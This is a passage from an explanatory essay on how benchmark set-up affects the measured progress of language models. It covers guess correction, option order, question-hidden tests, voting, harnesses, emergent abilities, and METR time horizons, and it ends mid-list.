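A model's score can also change because of how the tester asks the questions, even if the model has never seen them before. Such a change, with the content of the questions held constant, is called a format effect. It can come from the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, the program that reads the answers, or the number of attempts and tools the model gets. These effects can be as large as several years of progress. For example, PaLM's score on grade-school word problems rose from 18% to 57% when testers changed only the solved examples they showed it.

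### Correcting for guesses

The correction for blind guessing in the bar exam and GPQA tables works for any number of options. If a test taker scores p on questions with m options, the estimated share of answers they knew is

(p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Corrected for guessing, GPT-3.5's score of 50.3% on the bar exam's four-option questions becomes (0.503 − 0.25)/0.75, or 34%, and GPT-4's 75.7% becomes 68%. The published score rose by half from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the corrected score doubled. The correction is smaller when questions have more options. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the 16-option law questions in *LEXam* (2025), or 49% after correction.

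The formula assumes that test takers either know an answer or guess blindly. Bommarito and Katz had GPT-3.5 rank its top three choices on the bar exam, which allows a check. If it had known 34% of the answers and guessed the rest, the right answer would have been among its top two choices 67% of the time and among its top three 83% of the time. The actual figures were 71% and 88%. GPT-3.5 seems to have had some partial knowledge, though gaps of four or five points on 200 questions are weak evidence of it.

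The correction also doesn't account for how tempting the wrong options are. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) tested an open model on 981 questions with five options each, then on the same questions with ten. The corrected score fell from 92.1% to 81.2%. It would have stayed the same if the formula had removed the whole effect of the number of options.

### Moving the options

In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, answers a multiple-choice question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model correctly picks A, heat. When the researchers move heat to B, C or D, the model still picks A.

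In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured how much a model's score could depend on the order of the answer options. They used the answer key to find the best and worst order for each question.

| Task | GPT-4: original order | GPT-4: worst to best | GPT-3.5: original order | GPT-3.5: worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
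| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2%–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6%–98.7% |
| High-school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3%–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3%–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4%–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7%–74.3% |

In law, GPT-4 answered about 53% of the questions correctly in any order and got 22% wrong in any order. Its results on the remaining quarter depended on the order, as did GPT-3.5's on half of the questions. These ranges show how many of the correct answers could have become wrong in a different order. A random shuffle would not necessarily move GPT-4's score by 12 points, because some questions would change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

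Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think the order of the answer options matters mainly when a model is uncertain between two plausible ones. One of their order-sensitive questions asks what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive". Adding solved examples to the prompt did little to reduce the effect of order.

Newer models are less affected by the order of the answer options. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about photographs, shuffling the options changed the models' overall accuracy by at most 1.4 points, though one model's score on a single type of task moved by 6.9. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used questions about videos to compare how often models chose each position with how often that position was correct. Phi-3.5, a small model, chose the last of six options 7.5 points less often than it was correct. Leading models no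 longer favoured the first option, but they still chose the last one slightly too rarely.

### Hiding the question

A test taker who sees only the options should do no better than chance. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks, showing them the options without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model clearly beat always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test for which a machine wrote the wrong options and people wrote the right ones.

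The team checked whether the models had memorised the answers by showing them each question with the options left blank, or with the correct answer beside all four letters. A model could then know the official letter only by remembering it, and accuracy stayed near the baseline.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%. The extra options made guessing harder but also made the right answer easier to recognise. A model without this training may not use such clues, and the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it was prompted but not trained.

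This effect can grow as models improve. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges, removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, and tested other models on the remaining 8,128. The scores with the question visible are from a sample of about 400.

| Model | Question hidden | Question visible |
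|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 42.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B appears to beat chance only because it answered A 92% of the time and A was correct on 29% of the questions. Ovcharov moved the correct option to each of the four positions in turn to separate such habits from recognition of the right answer. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy in each position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201%.

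One example shows how a model can pick the right answer with the question hidden. The question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code, so someone who knows the code could pick it without seeing the question. The result therefore partly reflects legal knowledge. LEXam has options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question, and models scored no better than chance on a four-option version of it with the question hidden.

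In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) also argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, when shown only the answer options. The researchers read the reasoning of three other models and found some shallow tricks, such as picking the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess meant the same as the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. The written reasoning may not reflect how the models chose, although it passed three standard checks.

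### Taking the right answer away

Another experiment replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) did this to 13,346 MMLU questions in *None of the Others*. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did it to medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: replaced | Medicine: original | Medicine: replaced |
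|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 51% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 88% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 70B version on MMLU) | 72% | 60% | 93% | 84% |

Both teams see the drops as a sign that models match familiar answers instead of reasoning. Reasoning models lost less, which fits that explanation. But GPT-3.5's 9% is far below the 25% that random guessing would score, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is usually a wrong answer in real exams, and a model may have learned that.

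The replacement also makes a question harder, because the test taker has to reject every other option instead of recognising one good answer. Sometimes it makes the question unsound. If an exam asks for the best treatment and that option is removed, the second best becomes a reasonable answer. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 altered questions and used only 68. Sánchez Salido and colleagues excluded questions that were clearly incompatible with the change, but nobody with specialist knowledge checked the thousands that remained. Some of the drop on MMLU may therefore come from faulty questions.

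### Longer lists and free answers

Most users ask a chatbot a question without listing four possible answers. Chandak and colleagues tested models the same way and had a second model compare each reply with the official answer, a method they call answer matching. This is easier than judging a reply without the official answer. On hard competition mathematics, where a program can check free answers exactly, even a small matching model agreed with the program almost perfectly. Multiple-choice results agreed with it poorly, mostly because models picked the right option on questions they couldn't answer without seeing the options.

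On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that make sense without answer options, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20%, and the best models in the study reached only 60%. Part of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 80% on four-option questions means it knows about 73% of the answers. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the ranking, while some open models with good multiple-choice scores dropped sharply.

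The gap between multiple-choice and free-answer accuracy tends to be smaller for stronger models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy on questions about the news was 11 points higher with multiple choice than with free answers for Gemini 3 Pro, and 21 points higher for GPT-4o mini.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options but make elimination harder by combining the options from several questions on the same topic into one list. The model must match each question to an answer. For GPQA, each list has 20 options for five questions. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing.

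| Model | GPQA: separate | GPQA: pooled | MMLU-Pro: separate | MMLU-Pro: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% (85%) | 81.2% (80%) | 89.8% (89%) | 88.6% (88%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% (54%) | 50.8% (48%) | 76.5% (74%) | 68.7% (68%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.1% (35%) | 37.6% (34%) | 72.5% (69%) | 51.8% (50%) |

The team concludes that weaker models depend more on elimination. The corrected scores support this on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma loses 19 points and Gemini about one, but not on GPQA. Gemma's GPQA score falls by 13.5 points before the correction and by about one after it, so most of the drop came from losing lucky guesses.

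The same team also removed some answers from the pooled lists and allowed the models to reply "none". Seven of eight open models still gave an answer to at least 87% of the questions whose answer had been removed. When the same questions were in ordinary multiple-choice form, with "none of these" listed as an option, the share that Qwen3-32B answered fell from 99% to 52%. How often a model replies "none" therefore depends heavily on whether the test lists it as an option.

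### The prompt and the marking program

Strong models are less sensitive to the wording of instructions. Ovcharov gave three models the judges' exam questions with five different instructions, including one that simply asked the model to choose an option and one that told it it was an expert. Scores varied by 0.5 points for GPT-5.6, 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 for Amazon's weaker Nova Pro.

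Asking for a chain of thought also affects scores less than it used to. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested models from different years on logic problems. Instructions to reason step by step, along with solved examples, helped the models of December 2023. With later models, such as GPT-4o and o3, scores changed much less, probably because developers had trained them to write out their reasoning without being asked.

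Even with the same questions and the same model, two evaluation programs can produce different scores. In June 2023 the company Hugging Face, which ran a public ranking of open models, looked into why its MMLU scores didn't match published ones. It compared three programs:

| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU's original code | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
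| HELM, from Stanford | The most probable next token of any kind | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness | The most probable full answer, letter and text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA beat Falcon by more than six points with the first two programs, but its score was 15 points lower with the third, which put it behind Falcon. Readers who saw results from only one program could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which model was better, depending on the program.

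Marking rules are still a problem. When the Turkish project replaced its scoring rule with a stricter one, the scores of 22 models fell by 2 to 13 points.

### Votes and the Gemini claim

A tester can let a model answer each question several times and take the majority vote. This helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model answers five times and needs at least three correct answers. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, voting raises that to 68%, but it lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Across a test, the two effects can nearly cancel. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), voting raised GPT-4o's multiple-choice score only from 56.7% to 57.9% and Claude 3.5's from 61.5% to 63.5%.

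Voting helps more when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right one can then win with far less than half the votes. This is partly why o1 gained nine points from voting on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number up to 999.

Having a model make several attempts and choosing the one to which it gives the highest probability can barely change the score. When Bommarito and Katz tried this on the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 49.5% with one attempt, 50.3% when the answer was chosen from two attempts and 50.2% when it was chosen from four.

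In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra, its largest model, was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, with 90.0%. It compared this with GPT-4's 86.4%. OpenAI had obtained that figure with five solved examples and one answer per question. Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted, and if not, the program used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google's technical report also has the scores that a fair comparison needs:

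| Set-up | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought, combined | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points in the first set-up, and Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 in the second. Google's headline comparison used GPT-4's score from the first set-up and Gemini Ultra's from the second, which gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points.

MMLU's creators estimated the human score of 89.8% without having a group of experts take the test. They used the results of top candidates in real exams where they had them, and made an educated guess for other subjects. With about 14,000 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so a lead of 0.2 points would be within sampling error even if the human figure were exact.

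### Effort, tools and ARC-AGI-3

More reasoning helps when the answer has to be worked out. It raised GPT-5's multiplication score from 14% to 98%, but it makes no difference when the model can recall the answer. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 questions from Spanish specialist exams correctly both with and without reasoning.

Memory and tools matter most in long tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with OpenAI's harness (another word for a scaffold) as with the official one. OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can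 continue. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

ARC Prize has since published scores for both kinds of set-up. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while a "provider adapter" uses features of the developer's own system.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
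| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% and a cost of $26,000 for that run. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, the model was already at its maximum reasoning effort, so no higher setting was available to close the gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter to reach 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

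Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the 99.9%. The harness did add 37 points, but the model had improved too. Without those points, GPT-6 Astra scored about 63% on ARC Prize's set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 33% there, because its score could triple without passing 100%. Astra therefore did nearly twice as well or better, unless the set-up changed between July and September.

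### The best possible score or the ordinary one

One view is that testers should report the best result they can get from a model. A poor set-up can hide an ability, which matters to anyone checking whether a model could do something dangerous. OpenAI's experience supports this view. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing mathematics problem and finished a Pokémon game, so its low score on simple puzzles suggested that something was wrong with the test conditions. Businesses can also build a good harness once and use it every day.

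The other view is that testers should report what an ordinary user gets. Chandak and colleagues argue that models' written replies are what matter in practice, because people see those. Sánchez Salido and colleagues give models no solved examples for a similar reason. Few users would ask a question 32 times and count the answers. A standard set-up also makes models from different companies easier to compare, since no developer can tune the set-up to its own product.

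In 2022, users had to know how to ask for a chain of thought, but many chatbots now reason and run code without being told to. A timeline of what ordinary users get therefore reflects improvements in products as well as in models.

Reporting the best score also lets luck inflate the result. If a tester tried seven equally good prompts, each on a separate set of 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy was 50%, the best score would on average be almost 5 points too high. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when every prompt is tested on the same questions. OpenAI avoided this problem in GPT-4's exams by designing the set-up on one group of exams and reporting results on another.

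GPT-4 passes the bar exam with both the plainest and the most helpful of Martínez's prompts, so the choice between the two views matters little there. It matters more on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 Astra has either solved the whole test or still fails three-tenths of it, depending on the view one takes.

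## Sudden jumps, ceilings and the measurement of pace

If the usual pass mark for the bar exam were 210 instead of 270, ChatGPT would have passed before GPT-4 did, and if it were 300, GPT-4 would have failed. The date of the milestone therefore depends on the pass mark as well as on the model.

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow or only appear to because of the usual scoring rules.

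### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. Size here means either the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numerical settings) or the amount of computation used in training. On a graph of score against size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, so extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

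"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) includes an arithmetic example that tests addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models also jumped, at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models from several families with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

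GPT-3 needed only a fifth as many parameters as LaMDA to do the same sums, so a threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues accept this and expect better training data to lower the thresholds. They also describe a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later beat chance.

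### Partial credit

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact match could disguise gradual improvement as emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper from Stanford, argue that scoring rules explain most of the reported jumps. In their model, the average error per token, called the loss, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

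loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−loss). The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is that probability raised to the power L, as with the compounding errors in arithmetic. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L × (1 − exp(−loss)), which changes much more evenly. In the invented example below, answers have five tokens and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

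| Parameters | Loss | One token right | All five right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would probably get none or one right. The ability would seem to appear at 10 billion parameters, although the loss had been falling at the same rate all along.

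Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models grew. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers improved steadily with size. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the small models beat chance under exact match. However, they tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so their results can't rule out a sharper rise within that 26-fold gap.

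They found a similar pattern in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. But the team also rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

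### What later work found

Jason Wei replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Marcus makes the same point about multiplication. Counting wrong digits also doesn't measure how close an answer is. If the sum is 378, 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit. But partial credit is useful for prediction, because it reveals progress before a model gets whole answers right. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which scores will jump or when, so the jumps remain unpredictable in that sense.

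Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, over the course of training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers, under any scoring rule. This shows that real thresholds are possible, but the task was built to have one, so it provides little evidence about exams or programming.

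Recent surveys still treat the suddenness of some abilities as an open question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under one measure and gradual under a finer one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested. The evidence so far suggests that the jump in arithmetic came mostly from the scoring, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests may have a real turning point.

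Most of Shumer's milestones came after any such turning point. GPT-3.5 already scored well above chance on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions and wrote almost half of HumanEval's short functions correctly, so GPT-4's much higher scores weren't emergence in Wei's sense. SWE-bench fits that definition better because the best model started at 2%, although better models weren't the only reason scores later rose.

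### Predicting GPT-4's programming ability

OpenAI tested how predictable progress was while it was training GPT-4. Before training ended, the company recorded predictions of the model's results on HumanEval, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. For a group of problems, OpenAI assumed that

−(average of log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k),

where C is the training computation and α and k are positive constants that it estimated from the small models.

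Because of the logarithm, a rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. The measure can show progress on problems that a model nearly always fails. It needs many attempts, though, because a pass rate of zero has no usable logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty.

The prediction for the third-easiest group, shown in OpenAI's graph, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. These predictions did not cover GPT-4's overall score of 67.0%, a plain average that includes the hardest problems. They are still good evidence that the ability to write short functions grew smoothly over a thousandfold increase in computation.

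The method works for models that a company trains in the same way at different sizes. It could not have predicted the gains from a new kind of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1. OpenAI also reports a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better.

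### Saturation

A benchmark can also distort steady progress because it covers a limited range of difficulty. Models that are too weak for it all score near chance, and those that are strong enough all score near the top. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. HumanEval took about two years. On GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro, the best scores rose above 80% in about a year or less.

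Benchmark scores over time form a series of short, steep curves. Each new benchmark starts with low scores because its makers chose questions that current models couldn't answer, sometimes by testing the questions on the models first, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The low start therefore doesn't mean that models got worse. The steepness doesn't show how fast they improved, because it also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level, whereas the same progress produces a slow rise on a test with a wide range of difficulty.

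Even within one test, a percentage point doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. If scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve as ability increases, going from 90% to 97% takes about three times as much improvement in ability as going from 50% to 60%. Joining the GSM8K curve to the AIME curve by eye therefore doesn't show the pace of progress in mathematics.

### One scale for many benchmarks

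Two benchmarks can be compared if some models have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use such overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b is higher when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 published and internal scores. Since only differences matter, the team fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

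GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of σ(1.60), or 83%. OpenAI reported 87.5%.

| Model | Released | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 1.97 |
| o1, high effort | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3, high effort | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 2.65 |

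Three-quarters of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 came in the last seven of 21 months, so a timeline with one milestone per year makes the pace look more even than it was. Some of that rise reflects the extra computation o1 uses for each answer.

Over the whole period, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues let the trend change once, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still found one 38% of the time on average. The break also comes five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models do not fully explain it.

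The Epoch Capabilities Index, shown in the graph that opens Jack Clark's lecture, uses the same approach with different units. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warned that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for other models. These estimates come from much the same data as Ho and colleagues' result, so they support it less than they seem to. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

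Ho and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their scale:

- One number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images.
- The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the scale inherits their faulty answer keys and inconsistent test conditions.
- Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same.
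- The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

The scale also treats a step from 1.6 to 1.8 as equal to one from 2.4 to 2.6. This follows from the assumed curve. With a different curve, the same scores might show more or less acceleration, so the ranking of models is more reliable than any claim about how much faster progress has become.

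### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, the organisation whose figures Shumer cites, uses a scale with a more familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. For each model, the team fitted the curve

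chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time that people need for a task and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%.

The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the formula gives it a 20% chance on a five-hour task. These rates are averages across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular task near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks of one and a half to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

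Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates with more tasks and new testing software.

| Model | First estimate (minutes) | Revised estimate (minutes) | Confidence interval of the revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
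| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Doubling every 131 days means growing about sevenfold each year, compared with 3.4-fold at the original rate. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is enough to change the measured pace even if the models stay the same.

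Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated how difficulty for AI varies with task length, without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in February 2025. The time horizons of 2023 and 2024 models were therefore growing through the range where difficulty hardly rose, so their doublings probably overstate how much the models improved.

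This can't explain all of the acceleration. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, beyond the easy stretch. That is a doubling about every 113 days, though the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to allow a much slower pace.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, yet quickly finish other tasks that take people a very long time. The measured time also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code.

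The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR usually takes a task's length from successful human attempts and treats it as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these lengths changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that a particular model can do two-hour tasks. This assumes that METR didn't use stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

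METR's measure has begun to saturate too. In the revised task set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May 2026 METR added a warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but remained weaker at tasks that require judgement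 than at coding. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts show how surprising the milestones were. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of high-school contest problems, to reach 12.7% in 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% with majority voting, a method the forecasters may not have had in mind, but even its single-answer score was more than two and a half times the forecast.

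Bommarito and Katz forecast that a language model would pass the bar exam within 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 and its passing results about three months later, so the forecast was right, if cautious. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before Bommarito and Katz made their forecast. The date of the bar exam milestone is therefore the date of release, seven months after training ended.

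OpenAI's HumanEval predictions were more accurate than the MATH forecast, but the company knew how much computation it was about to use and had smaller models trained the same way. Outsiders have to extend a public trend, which fails when developers find a new method. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the data available in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

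METR's original trend now has the same problem. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about seven hours by May 2026. That month, METR introduced its 16-hour warning in the same update as its first estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that the model's horizon was already beyond the range METR could measure.

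## From exam score to real work: the argument examined

Test scores and time horizons show how quickly models are improving at tests. Most people care about them because they expect the same models to do the work that the tests stand for. That expectation rests on five premises:

1. The score is correct.
2. The questions were new to the model.
3. The result doesn't hang on how the testers asked.
4. The exam measures in a model what it measures in a person.
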